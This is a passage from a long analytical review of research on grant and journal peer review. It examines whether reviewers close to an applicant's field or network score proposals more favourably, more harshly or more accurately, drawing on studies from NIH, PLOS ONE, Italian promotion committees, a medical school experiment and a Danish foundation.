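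Even a tenth of a point makes a visible difference to rejections. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that an author's past co-author recommends rejection 7.1% of the time, and a reviewer three or more steps away 20.4% of the time.

However, closeness and the reviewers' prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores among reviewers of the same manuscript, so reviewers mostly disagree for other reasons. *PLOS ONE* also let authors suggest reviewers at the time, and more than half of the past co-authors who reviewed a manuscript had been nominated by its authors. Authors presumably chose people who would like the paper, so the bonus may partly reflect which co-authors reviewed rather than how co-authors behave in general. A funder that picks its own reviewers might see less favour.

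The study also can't show which reviewer was wrong. If a co-author gives a manuscript 3 and a stranger gives it 2.6, the co-author may be too kind or the stranger too harsh. If the manuscript has a single correct score, at least one of them is wrong, but excluding the co-author improves the decision only if the error is hers.

### Friends, tastes and schools of thought

Co-authors tend to share interests as well as a social tie, so reviewers' favour towards authors close to them in the co-authorship network could have several causes. Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to separate three of them because each calls for a different remedy.

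The reviewers might be helping their friends, which the researchers call nepotism. A funder could deal with that by removing the closest reviewers. Or reviewers and authors might share tastes on vague criteria such as "significance", in which case it would help to score technical soundness separately. One panel member in an earlier study by the sociologist Michèle Lamont worried that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". Finally, reviewers and authors might belong to the same school of thought, or camp.

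Neuroscientists disagree about how far findings in mice apply to humans. A reviewer who thinks they rarely apply will in good faith call a mouse paper invalid if it draws conclusions about people, while a reviewer from the author's own school of thought won't see a problem.

*PLOS ONE* instructed reviewers not to consider significance, which should have removed differences of taste. Close reviewers were still more favourable, and agreement between reviewers was only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as at ordinary journals. Some reviewers may have ignored the instructions.

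Nepotism also seemed unlikely to be the full explanation. The journal accepts about 70% of submissions and has almost unlimited space, so reviewers have little reason to do favours. Even among reviewers who had never written with the authors, those two steps away in the co-authorship network scored manuscripts 0.09 points higher than those further out, although neither group had much to gain. The gap between co-authors and reviewers two steps away was 0.14, and the researchers could not distinguish the two gaps statistically. This gradual decline is what we would expect if people's views diverge as they get further apart in the network, whereas a bonus based only on friendship should stop at the co-authors.

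The researchers call these arguments suggestive, which seems right. The pattern was less regular after the first round. Co-authors still gave scores 0.30 points higher than reviewers two steps away did, but in the other pairings the more distant reviewer was very slightly more generous. A reviewer two steps away may also have more to gain than it appears, for example if the author trained the reviewer's closest collaborator.

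If schools of thought do explain much of the favour, ordinary conflict-of-interest rules miss most of it. Committees sometimes notice such favour themselves. Teplitskiy and colleagues retell a case from Travis and Collins's study of British physics committees, in which all the reports on one grant came from a single school of thought. A committee member asked for more reports because the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

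If an editor excludes the whole school, the remaining experts may come from rival schools. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe this as a choice between a "positive" expert inside the school and a "negative" one outside it. They recommend using reviewers from several schools, who can tell the editor which assumptions they don't share and how much depends on those assumptions. Their evidence therefore better supports the claim that close reviewers show favour than the proposal to exclude them.

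They also describe how favour could build up over time. A funder that chooses reviewers only for their expertise will probably pick members of large schools, because there are more of them. Applicants from large schools then tend to get friendly reviewers, while applicants from small schools get outsiders. Poor reviews leave the small schools with fewer publications and less status, which makes it harder for them to grow.

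### Optimism without bad faith

Even a reviewer who has no friends in her field and nothing to gain from its success may overrate it, because she chose to work in it. *The Quality of Expertise* (Van Wesep, 2016) argues that we should expect experts to be biased for this reason. People research a question only if they believe the research will be fruitful. If people's beliefs about how fruitful it will be are right on average, those who choose the question must be too optimistic on average.

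Suppose five equally able students consider a career studying pesticides and nerve cells. The true value of this research is 5, but nobody knows that. The students guess 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so their average is correct. Each could do other work worth 5.5. The two who guessed 6 and 7 become neurotoxicologists, and the other three go elsewhere. Twenty years later, a funder needs someone who understands pesticide research. The two neurotoxicologists value it at 6.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high even though neither has done anything wrong.

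In The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), Feiler applies the same logic to hiring. The more employers overestimate a candidate, the more likely they are to hire that candidate, so on average they overestimate the people they hire.

Van Wesep adds that the size of the bias depends on the question. In the example, the bias grows if the question's value is harder to guess. If the students had guessed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the two who chose the field would value it at 8 on average, which is 3 points too high. This would make close reviewers least reliable about new and speculative fields.

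This kind of optimism is hard to remove. Adding more neurotoxicologists to the committee doesn't help, because everyone in the field passed through the same filter and shares the bias. Li makes a related point about NIH reviewers, who chose their own research areas and then spent years on graduate study and building laboratories.

Experience should correct some of the optimism. Someone who has worked on pesticides for twenty years knows far more about the question than she did as a student, and she has probably noticed if it was a dead end. But researchers who lose faith in a field may leave it, and then the people available to review are again the optimists.

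The example also shows a problem with excluding close reviewers. The three students who went elsewhere guessed 3, 4 and 5, an average of 4, so they undervalue the question by one point. If the funder bars the two neurotoxicologists and asks these three instead, it replaces an overestimate with an underestimate. Averaging all five guesses would give the right answer.

Because this optimism raises a whole field equally, it matters mainly when different fields compete for the same money. Van Wesep's argument is therefore a reason not to let neurotoxicologists decide how much money neurotoxicology gets, but a much weaker reason to stop them from ranking neurotoxicology proposals.

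### People who never apply

All of these estimates cover only people who submitted something. Li told the American Economic Association that bias also affects newcomers, because a college student from a minority group or a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. Some research networks also divide along gender lines, so favouring people in one's own network could preserve old inequalities even if no reviewer cares about an applicant's sex.

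If the prospect of favouritism keeps good scientists from applying, committees could choose well among the applications they receive and still fund worse science than they might have. Li does not estimate how many people stay away, and an estimate would be hard to make because people who never enter a field leave no applications to count.

Italy's system for academic promotion offers a partial test. Researchers there must pass a national evaluation before they can become associate or full professors. After candidates register, a lottery picks the five evaluators for each committee from a pool. Two equally connected candidates may therefore find that, by luck, one has a colleague on the committee and the other doesn't. Candidates can still withdraw once the names are public. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019), in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*,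 studied about 69,000 applications from 2012. Candidates withdrew about 10,000 of these after learning who the evaluators were.

Bagues and colleagues found that candidates whose committee included a colleague, co-author or PhD adviser were 3 percentage points less likely to apply. If people avoid committees where they expect others to have the advantage, these candidates should have been more likely to apply. The connection still raised their chance of qualifying by 4.5 percentage points relative to comparable candidates, counting those who did not apply. Evaluators also rated their own connections more highly than the other members of the same committee did.

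Bagues and colleagues prefer the explanation that connected candidates know more about their chances. A candidate who failed had to wait two years before trying again, so a weak candidate did better to withdraw and improve his record. Those who withdrew were mainly connected candidates with weak records. They don't seem to have withdrawn for fear of a hostile acquaintance, because they were more likely to apply to the same evaluators a year later, and to succeed.

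The result could reverse where the penalty for failure is larger. In a simple version of their model, passing is worth 1, failing carries a penalty of C, and half of all evaluators are strict enough to fail a weak candidate. A weak candidate who doesn't know which kind he will face can expect 1/2 − C/2 from applying, so he applies if C is below 1. A connected weak candidate knows the evaluator's standards and applies only if she is lenient.

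| Cost of failing | Weak candidates without a connection | Weak candidates with a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All apply | Half apply |
| Above 1 | None apply | Half apply |

In the bottom row, outsiders stay away while insiders still apply, which is the pattern that worries Li. Funders may well be in that row, because a grant proposal takes months to prepare. The Italian candidates seem to have been in the top row, because registering took them almost no effort. They were also already academics, and their connections were social ties, so we can infer little from the result about a student deciding whether to enter a field, or about an applicant whose only disadvantage is that nobody on the committee shares her approach.

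How much excluding close reviewers would reduce deterrence also depends on what applicants know about the review process. When Li wrote, NIH applicants usually knew who most of a study section's permanent members were, so a researcher could look at the list and decide that the committee did not suit her work. The ERC names only its panel chairs before a funding round is over, so its applicants have to judge by the reputation of the whole system. A rule against close reviewers would encourage them only if they knew about it and believed that it worked.

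## The case that close reviewers are too harsh

In a randomised experiment at a US medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. A rule against close reviewers assumes that they favour such work. If close reviewers are generally harsher, excluding them would give their fields an advantage over others rather than remove one.

### An experiment with 150 proposals

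Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, built their experiment into the school's grant competition on endocrine (hormone system) disease. In the first stage, scientists applied individually and submitted only ideas, which could cover any way of making progress on the disease. The school received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The twelve best each won $2,500 and formed the basis for a second stage worth $1 million.

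The researchers recruited 142 of the school's most published scientists as reviewers. About a third had published on the disease, a third had not, but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. Each reviewer scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. The reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 for each proposal.

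Reviewers in this experiment received proposals at random, so close and distant reviewers got equally good proposals on average. A consistent gap between their scores must therefore come from the reviewers. In the NIH study, by contrast, Li had to work out whether applicants with close reviewers were simply better scientists.

The researchers measured closeness by how much a proposal's keywords overlapped with those of a reviewer's papers. A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings, a standard list of about 26,600 keywords for indexing medical articles. The reviewers' papers already had these labels. The researchers then ranked every pair of reviewer and proposal from closest to most distant. This measures closeness in topic and method, but not whether the reviewer and applicant belong to the same camp, since rival camps can share keywords.

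Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. The keyword measure gave a larger difference. In their strictest model, Boudreau and colleagues compared scores for the same proposal and adjusted for each reviewer's general leniency. They estimated that the most distant reviewer would score a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest one, though anything from about 0.2 to 1.5 points is plausible. The 0.86-point difference is half the standard deviation in scores (1.7 points) that remains after accounting for each proposal's and each reviewer's usual score.

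All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment compares, say, a neurotoxicologist with a cardiologist. We can't infer from it how someone outside medicine, such as a historian, would score the same proposals.

It also shows only that close reviewers are harsher than distant ones, because nobody measured how good the proposals were. Suppose a pesticide proposal has five flaws, each of which should lower its score by one point out of ten. A cardiologist sees two of them and gives it 8, while a neurotoxicologist sees all five and gives it 5. The correct score is 5, so the cardiologist is too generous. The neurotoxicologist would be too harsh if the proposal also had strengths that only a specialist could recognise and she gave those less attention than the flaws.

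### Rivalry, uncertainty or a sharper eye for flaws

Boudreau and colleagues reject the explanation that close reviewers mark down their competitors. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased. Rivalry should be fiercest between people doing nearly the same work, so it would have made scores drop sharply for the very closest pairs. Highly novel proposals close to a reviewer's own work, which should threaten her most, received no clear extra penalty. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each reviewer, almost all were harsher on closer work. Senior scientists, who may have more to protect, did not differ clearly from junior ones.

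These results make it unlikely that a few jealous reviewers caused the whole effect, but some of the tests are weak. The test for close and novel proposals used only 689 of the 2,130 scores and could have missed an effect larger than 0.86 points. A mild reluctance to help competitors could also grow gradually with closeness, which would produce the same steady fall in scores.

The researchers found that distant reviewers gave higher scores than close reviewers, and that the distant reviewers' scores were no more scattered. Greater uncertainty among distant reviewers doesn't seem to explain this. Uncertainty alone should make scores more scattered without changing the average, and if it made reviewers cautious, it should lower their scores.

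Boudreau and colleagues therefore prefer a third explanation, that specialists notice more about a proposal and that most of what they notice is bad. A proposal's promise is usually easy to see because the applicant has every reason to point it out, but only someone who knows the field will spot a flaw such as a planned dose that would kill the rats.

This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out the others, and they did not count the flaws each reviewer found. They also compared two rankings of the 150 proposals, one based on all the reviewers and one based only on each proposal's closest reviewers. A proposal's position differed by an average of 31.8 places between the two, compared with the roughly 50 we would expect from two random orderings.

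Some of that difference must be noise, since the second ranking relies on fewer scores. Boudreau and colleagues tried to remove some of the noise by correcting the closest reviewers' scores for differences in leniency and distance. If noise explained the whole difference, this should have brought the two rankings together, but among the best proposals it moved them further apart. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists see subtle differences between strong proposals. It could also mean that specialists have different tastes.

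Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of publication text similarity between reviewers and authors*, studied the public reviews of 2,147 papers in the journal *eLife*. They measured how similar the reviewers' publications were to the authors' and counted statistical terms in the reviews as a sign of rigour. Reviewers whose work was more similar to the authors' did not use significantly more of these terms.

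This is only weak evidence against the idea that specialists find more flaws. A neurotoxicologist doesn't need statistical terms to point out that the dose would kill any rat, and a cardiologist can ask for a larger sample in a field he knows nothing about. The study also covers only papers that *eLife* published, so it leaves out any manuscripts rejected because of specialists' objections.

### The penalty for novelty

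Novel proposals fared badly in the medical school experiment too. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science publications. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of those were new, its novelty would be 9%.

Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points. This estimate comes from the 689 scores for applicants inside the university, because the researchers could use those applicants' publication records to adjust for quality. In the same scores, distance had an effect of 1.48 points, so novelty had nearly twice the effect of distance. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel ones a little more novelty raised the score.

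The researchers assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty, so the most novel proposals may have been worse. The penalty for novelty did not shrink when they controlled for more measures of the applicant's record, which makes this less likely, but Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel ideas might be less valuable on average. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), they report that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

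If the penalty is a mistake, reviewers share it, so asking more of them would not remove it. Replacing close reviewers with distant ones probably wouldn't either, because the penalty did not differ clearly between the two groups, though this relies on the same imprecise test as before. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about the problem or giving them a statistic that shows how novel each proposal is.

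### Full applications with the applicant's name on them

Most funders show reviewers the applicant's name and ask for much more than six pages. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examined whether specialists are still harsh under those conditions, using 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, where all three researchers worked, had organised the reviews for an unnamed funder. The main text of each application ran to 15 to 20 pages, and the median budget was $1.4 million. Two reviewers scored each application without discussing it, and rated their own expertise on its subject.

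Reviewers scored applications 0.15 points worse on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of extra expertise. Gallo and colleagues calculate a difference of 0.84 points between the most and least expert reviewers, but hardly any reviewers were at the bottom of that range. Nine in ten said the application was at least in their general area of active research. Expertise explained only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

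Seniority also made a difference. The table, calculated from Gallo and colleagues' estimates, shows how much harsher reviewers became with each additional standard deviation of expertise. A junior scientist here is roughly an assistant professor.

| | Senior applicant | Junior applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | 0.09 points | 0.25 points |
| Junior reviewer | 0.24 points | 0.40 points |

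Expert reviewers were harshest when both they and the applicant were junior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers give more weight to an applicant's track record, which makes them more forgiving of flaws in the plan. That would also explain why expert reviewers were less harsh on senior applicants, who have longer records. But this explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no data on who knew whom or on how reviewers weighed a record against a plan.

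The study is weaker than the experiment in one important way. Most reviewers judged only one application, so the researchers could not check whether the same person was harsher on work closer to her own. People who call themselves experts may be stricter about everything, or reviewers may feel more expert on an application after finding a lot wrong with it.

The data also raise a problem for the idea that specialists see real flaws that others miss, because two specialists should then agree more often than two less expert reviewers. Gallo and colleagues checked how often both reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. For the best 15% of applications, pairs with higher expertise agreed 33% of the time and pairs with lower expertise 35%. For the rest, the figures were 82% and 81%. Among these weaker applications, the more expert pairs' scores were also slightly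 further apart. Specialists may each be finding different flaws, or finding the same ones and disagreeing about how serious they are.

### Reviewers who are also applicants

Some funders ask applicants to review each other, which gives reviewers a motive to be harsh. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), a paper on detecting strategic behaviour among such reviewers, points out that if the organisers average the scores, a reviewer who cares only about her own rank should give every rival the lowest possible score. If they ask her to rank the proposals instead, she has no such simple strategy, because her best ranking depends on how good her own proposal is.

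In *Community review*, Graham, Landrain and colleagues (2023) examined how applicants review in practice. They ran a review system for two volunteer networks developing responses to COVID-19. The system produced 614 reviews of 147 projects, and one network, Just One Giant Lab, used it to award grants of up to €4,000. About 65% of the reviewers had their own project in the competition. They scored other projects 0.52 points lower on a five-point scale than reviewers without a project did, even after the researchers adjusted for expertise.

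This gap looks like rivalry, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, Just One Giant Lab funded every project that scored above 3.5, so applicants could not improve their own chances by marking down another project, although they may not have realised this. Second, Graham and colleagues note that some of the reviewers without a project may have come because a team they liked invited them. If so, the gap would partly reflect these reviewers scoring their friends generously.

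The applicants did not give everyone the lowest score. Their detailed marks had a correlation of 0.28 with those of a project's other reviewers, the same as non-applicants' marks did.

Competing with an applicant for money is also different from being close to their work. The applicants knew less than other reviewers about the projects they judged, so their harshness did not come from expertise. Reviewers in this system who rated themselves more expert gave slightly higher scores, the opposite of what Gallo and colleagues found. The correlation was only 0.1, but it is a reason not to assume that specialists are generally harsher.

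### How favour and harshness can both be real

Li found that applicants did better when close reviewers had more influence on an NIH committee. That seems to contradict the medical school experiment, but the studies measured different things.

| | Medical school experiment | American Institute of Biological Sciences | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a reviewer close | Shared keywords | Her own rating of her expertise | Having cited the applicant |
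| Applicant's name | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| What reviewers read | An idea of about six pages | A full application | A full application with preliminary results |
| What the study measured | One reviewer's score | One reviewer's score | The committee's result |
| Effect of closeness | Lower score | Lower score | Higher chance of funding |

Hiding applicants' names can't be the only reason that the experiment and the NIH study disagree. Reviewers can only do favours when they know whose proposal they are reading, but the specialists in the middle column knew the names and were still harsher. Their scores also count against the idea that specialists are harsh only on short, undeveloped ideas.

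Names may still explain part of the difference. In their 2012 paper, Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers favoured past co-authors or applicants from their own hospital or organisation when names were hidden. But only 39 reviewer-applicant pairs shared an organisation and only 11 had written papers together, too few to rule out a modest effect.

How a study defines "close" may matter more. A reviewer who has cited an applicant knows the work and often thinks well of it, whereas a reviewer who shares keywords with an applicant may not have read the work or may not think much of it. Reviewers in the studies of ERC panels and *PLOS ONE* scored alone, as they did in the experiment, but the ERC reviewers favoured compatriots, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that the *PLOS ONE* reviewers favoured past co-authors. So reviewers may favour people they have ties to and still be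 harsh on work in their own area. A neurotoxicologist, for example, could be hard on pesticide proposals in general but easier on the few from people she admires.

This is still conjecture. To test it, someone would have to estimate both effects for the same reviewers, which the ERC data would allow.

Committee discussion could also let a harsh reviewer help an applicant. Suppose ten people are judging a pesticide proposal, and without a specialist they would all give it 6. A neurotoxicologist then replaces one of them. She sees more flaws than the others and gives it 5. But when someone objects that the dose looks unrealistic, she explains that it is standard, and four members raise their scores to 7. The average is now 6.3, even though her own score is the lowest.

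Li's method would record this as an advantage from having a close reviewer. This explanation would fit the different results well, but it too is conjecture, because without individual scores Li could not tell whether close reviewers gave applications low scores but argued in their favour.

Discussion seems to bring reviewers slightly closer together. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes an analysis by Carpenter and Corvillón of applications for telescope time. A measure of how much reviewers differed in their rankings was 2.59 based on their scores before meeting, and 2.40 after the panel's discussion. The figures do not show whether specialists did the persuading, or in which direction.

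### Who loses when harshness is uneven

Harshness, like favour, changes the ranking only when it affects some proposals more than others, as it does when only some happen to be assigned specialist reviewers.

Suppose a pesticide proposal and a kidney proposal are equally good, and each has three reviewers. The pesticide proposal's reviewers are all close to it, at the 20th percentile of distance, while the kidney proposal's are all at the 80th. The estimate of 0.86 points for the full range implies that the pesticide proposal will score about half a point lower. Boudreau and colleagues (2012) calculate that losing 0.24 points would lower a proposal by about seven places out of 150. At that rate, a proposal that loses half a point would drop about 15 places, which could easily decide whether it is among the twelve winners. If only one of the three pesticide reviewers were close, the proposal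 would drop about five places.

The pesticide applicant loses these places even if every flaw the neurotoxicologists found is real. The kidney proposal may have just as many flaws, but nobody who read it knew enough to see them.

Graham and colleagues similarly point out that applicants who review harshly do not distort the ranking if they are spread evenly across projects, as they were in the study's data. But Graham and colleagues also describe a fixed funding line of 3.5, and with a fixed line even uniform harshness can deny a project a grant. A project that other reviewers would have given 3.9 would get about 3.4 if all its reviewers were applicants, and would fall below the line.

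If close reviewers are harsher than others, this would hurt mainstream proposals most, because specialists are easiest to find for them. Teplitskiy and colleagues instead expected large schools of thought to benefit from friendly reviewers. A funder that doesn't know which effect is stronger in its field can't tell which applicants its choice of reviewers hurts.

A funder may be able to correct for close reviewers' harshness without excluding anyone. Boudreau and colleagues propose adjusting scores for how strict each reviewer generally is and how close her work is to each proposal. If a neurotoxicologist gives three equally close pesticide proposals 4, 5 and 7, the adjustment might raise the scores to 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5. The pesticide proposals could then compete fairly with those from other fields, and the funder would still have her opinion about which of them is best. Replacing her with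 a cardiologist would also remove the harshness, but the funder would lose that opinion.

The adjustment works only if each reviewer scores a fair number of proposals, as in the experiment, where each scored 15. It would not have worked for the funder that Gallo and colleagues studied, because when a reviewer scores only one application, a low score could mean either that she is strict or that the application is weak.

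## Whether close reviewers really predict better

Adjusting a close reviewer's scores for harshness or favour makes sense only if she judges proposals better than the person who would replace her. The main evidence that she does is Li's finding that NIH funding followed quality more closely when an applicant had a close permanent member on the committee. But Li measured quality by citations, and the people who cite a paper on pesticides and nerve cells, for example, are mostly neurotoxicologists, who read the same journals as the reviewer and admire much the same work. A reviewer who predicts citations well may therefore only be predicting what her colleagues will like.

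### What citations can't show

Suppose a project's citations depend partly on its worth and partly on how much its approach appeals to the field, perhaps because it uses a fashionable technique. The neurotoxicologist shares the field's taste, so her scores match the citations exactly. The distant reviewer doesn't share that taste, but she makes errors of her own.

| Proposal | Worth | Appeal to the field | Citations (and close reviewer's score) | Distant reviewer's score |
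|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | +3 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With money for two proposals, the close reviewer funds B and C, which are together worth 10, while the distant reviewer funds A and C, which are together worth 12. Anyone who checked their choices against citations would still conclude that the close reviewer was perfect and the distant one mediocre.

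Li accepts that citations are an imperfect measure and treats them as true quality plus an error. Pure luck in citations makes every reviewer look less accurate, so it does little harm to the comparison between them. The comparison is less reliable if the error includes something that close reviewers can see and distant ones can't, such as the appeal in the table. The conditions Li sets on the error, for example that it must not depend on whether the applicant has a close reviewer, are for measuring bias correctly. Her estimate of expertise also requires that close reviewers don't share the tastes of the people who cite the work.

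A related worry is the Matthew effect, the tendency of established scientists to collect credit because they are established. If famous applicants are cited whatever they write, and reviewers also favour them, the favour will look deserved. Li replies that her comparison holds the number of close reviewers constant, so the applicants' standing should be similar. She also adjusts for citations that their earlier papers received after the meeting, which no reviewer could have known about.

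This deals fairly well with fame, but not with taste. If a neurotoxicologist who is a permanent committee member shares her field's taste, her extra influence will make the committee follow that taste more closely. Funding would then track citations more closely, as Li found, even if she had no special insight into the work's value.

Li also counts "hit" papers, such as those in the most-cited 1% for their field and year, and found that removing close reviewers' influence would reduce hits by about the same percentage as total citations. By "field" she seems to mean the life sciences as a whole. If so, a paper from a small specialty would be unlikely to reach the top 1% without citations from outside that specialty, which makes hits somewhat better evidence of wide interest than total citations are. But a paper from a large specialty might reach the top 1% without outside citations, and Li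 does not count those separately.

Li's last reply is that her estimate of how many citations NIH would lose still holds even if citations are a poor measure of what NIH wants. That is correct, but the estimate helps only a funder that wants citations. NIH spent about $5,000 per citation in her sample, and Li acknowledges that this figure may not represent a citation's value to society. A funder that wants fewer farm workers to have nerve damage needs some other reason to think that citations lead to that result.

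### Four kinds of results at a Danish foundation

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, review work on forecasting in politics and consumer behaviour, where experts rarely beat simple rules such as assuming that a trend will continue. They expect expertise to help more with research proposals, because an outsider may not be able to follow them at all. For example, only someone who knows both the method and the field can tell whether another laboratory has a better method than the applicant's.

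They tested this at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mainly medical research, using 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018. Unlike Li, they had the score each reviewer gave before the committee met. (They mostly give the number of scores as 16,636 but once as 6,636, which would be barely one per proposal, although each proposal had at least two reviewers.) They measured closeness with a language model that compared the proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's publications. In their example, an endocrinologist's publications have a similarity of 0.41 to a proposal on brain disorders, 0.78 to one on colorectal cancer and 0.93 to one on treating pre-diabetes.

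For each funded project, they collected the number of publications and their citations, both as a raw count and relative to the average for the same field and year. They also collected Altmetric scores, which measure attention in places such as news reports, social media, policy documents and Wikipedia.

Rejected projects have no such results, which can hide a reviewer's skill. A proposal that was funded despite her low score probably had merits that someone else on the committee noticed, so it will tend to do better than her score predicts. Franzoni and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each proposal's chance of funding and accounting for it when comparing scores with results. The correction requires something that affects funding but not the research itself, and they used the reviewer's workload that month, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications. This choice is questionable because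 reviewers are busiest when a call attracts many applicants, and popular calls may attract different projects. However, they report that close reviewers' scores also predicted results better without the correction.

When the researchers ignored closeness, reviewers' scores predicted almost nothing. In three of the five earlier studies that Franzoni and colleagues review, panel scores also had little or no connection with later results. But closeness made a large difference to how well scores predicted results. The table shows how much lower a project's results were when a reviewer placed it one fifth further down the ranking.

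| Result | Reviewer of average closeness | Reviewer one standard deviation closer |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 11% lower | 21% lower |
| Citations | 31% lower | 52% lower |
| Citations relative to field and year | 21% lower | 38% lower |
| Altmetric score | 20% lower | 33% lower |

Franzoni and colleagues conclude that only experts' scores are predictive, because they split reviewers into the closest quarter and the rest, and the scores of the rest predicted none of the four results. The table suggests a smaller difference, since even reviewers of average closeness did better than chance.

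The close reviewers were also too optimistic. Franzoni and colleagues sorted projects into fifths by their results and counted how many fifths each reviewer was off by. Close reviewers made larger errors on average than distant reviewers. They were more accurate when they gave poor scores but less accurate when they gave the best ones.

This pattern may have a simpler explanation. A project can't do better than a top score predicts or worse than a bottom score predicts. So if projects scored by close reviewers did worse than other projects with the same scores, close reviewers would look inaccurate at the top of the scale and accurate at the bottom. The raw averages fit this explanation, since funded projects that close reviewers had scored did worse on all four measures. If so, close reviewers rank proposals better but score them too generously overall, which is roughly what Li found at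 NIH.

Three of the four results are still publications and citations. The Altmetric score is a better test of the objection, because journalists and civil servants are less likely to share the tastes of neurotoxicologists. Close reviewers' scores predicted it too, which is the best evidence so far that they see more than what their field will like. But this evidence isn't strong, because scientists promote each other's papers on social media, and reporters often find stories in prominent journals, where people from the same field decide what to publish.

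### Better-published judges in Italy

Italy's academic promotion system assigns reviewers by lottery, which neither Li nor Franzoni and colleagues could do. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used about 60,000 applications from the system's first round to test whether better-published evaluators choose better candidates. They measured each evaluator's record by counting articles in high-impact journals over the previous ten years.

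Better-published evaluators were stricter, which complicates the test. Suppose there is one candidate at each level of ability from 1 to 10, and a committee raises its pass mark from 6 to 7. The average ability of those who pass rises from 8 to 8.5, and the average of those who fail rises from 3 to 3.5, although the committee is no better at judging candidates. A committee that has become better at ranking candidates should raise the average of those who pass without raising the average of those who fail.

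Makany and Zinovyeva's results are what we would expect if evaluators with stronger records rank candidates better. When an evaluator whose record was one standard deviation above average replaced an average one, successful candidates later received more citations (by 1.1% of a standard deviation) and rejected candidates received fewer (by 0.5% of a standard deviation). Successful candidates for associate professor were also about 1 percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, compared with an average of 17%. These effects are small, but they come from changing only one committee member.

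The study tests the effect of evaluators' publication records, not their closeness to candidates. All the evaluators worked in the candidate's discipline, and Makany and Zinovyeva only controlled for a shared subfield, employer or co-authored paper. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding but did not predict results any better. If this finding is right, a strong record can't replace closeness. Perhaps a strong record helps only people who already know the field, as the Italian evaluators did.

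The lottery removes doubts about who judged whom, but the objection to citations also applies here. Evaluators who publish in high-impact journals gave more weight to articles in them, which tend to collect citations. Makany and Zinovyeva adjusted for candidates' existing records, so the result doesn't just reflect old papers. But academics also supply the later citations and decide on promotions, and if a discipline values the wrong work, its most successful members probably do too.

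### Confidence is not accuracy

Companies have to satisfy customers as well as experts, so a fund for companies might offer a better test. *When Cognitive Proximity Leads to Higher Evaluation Decision Quality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied Beijing Innofund, a city government fund for small technology firms. The fund assigns proposals at random to evaluators, who score them online without discussion. The researchers used 923 scores that 35 academic evaluators gave to 772 proposals in 2017, and classified each score by whether the proposal was outside, on the edge of or inside the evaluator's field of expertise.

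They report that the quality of decisions was highest at moderate closeness, but they measured quality by asking evaluators how confident they were in their own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6. Their estimates imply that confidence was about 14% higher on the edge of an evaluator's field than outside it, and only about 3% lower inside the field than on its edge. The evidence for any curve falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The curve was flatter among evaluators who had served in more rounds, so closeness seems to affect confidence less as evaluators gain experience.

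Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the confident evaluators were right, which the companies' later sales or survival could have shown. A funder shouldn't treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, because the close reviewers in Denmark made larger errors than distant ones when they were most enthusiastic.

### Why a proposal has no agreed true score

Researchers can't easily settle whether close reviewers predict better, because proposals have no correct score. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) explain why no such score exists, a problem they faced when testing how well language models score proposals.

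Thelwall and colleagues studied 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Scores from two reviewers of the same application had an average correlation of only 0.24. The correlation between members of the final panels was higher, at 0.38. They think this may be because panel members use the scale more consistently. But panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they may have agreed more because they had read the same opinions.

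Thelwall and colleagues note that in a field with competing schools of thought, a score may depend on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's beliefs. Suppose reviewers from one school give a proposal 9 and reviewers from the other give it 3. A panel of three will average 7 if two of them come from the first school and 5 if two come from the second, so the same proposal's score depends on whom the funder asked.

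Waiting for the results has a different problem, because good ideas can fail through bad luck. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Suppose one project has a one in five chance of producing something worth 100, and another is certain to produce something worth 10. The first is the better choice, worth 20 on average, but four times out of five the reviewer who chose it will seem to have chosen badly.

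Luck of this kind evens out over hundreds of proposals, so researchers can compare groups of reviewers even if they can't judge an individual decision. Shared taste can still skew the comparison, because its effect doesn't average out.

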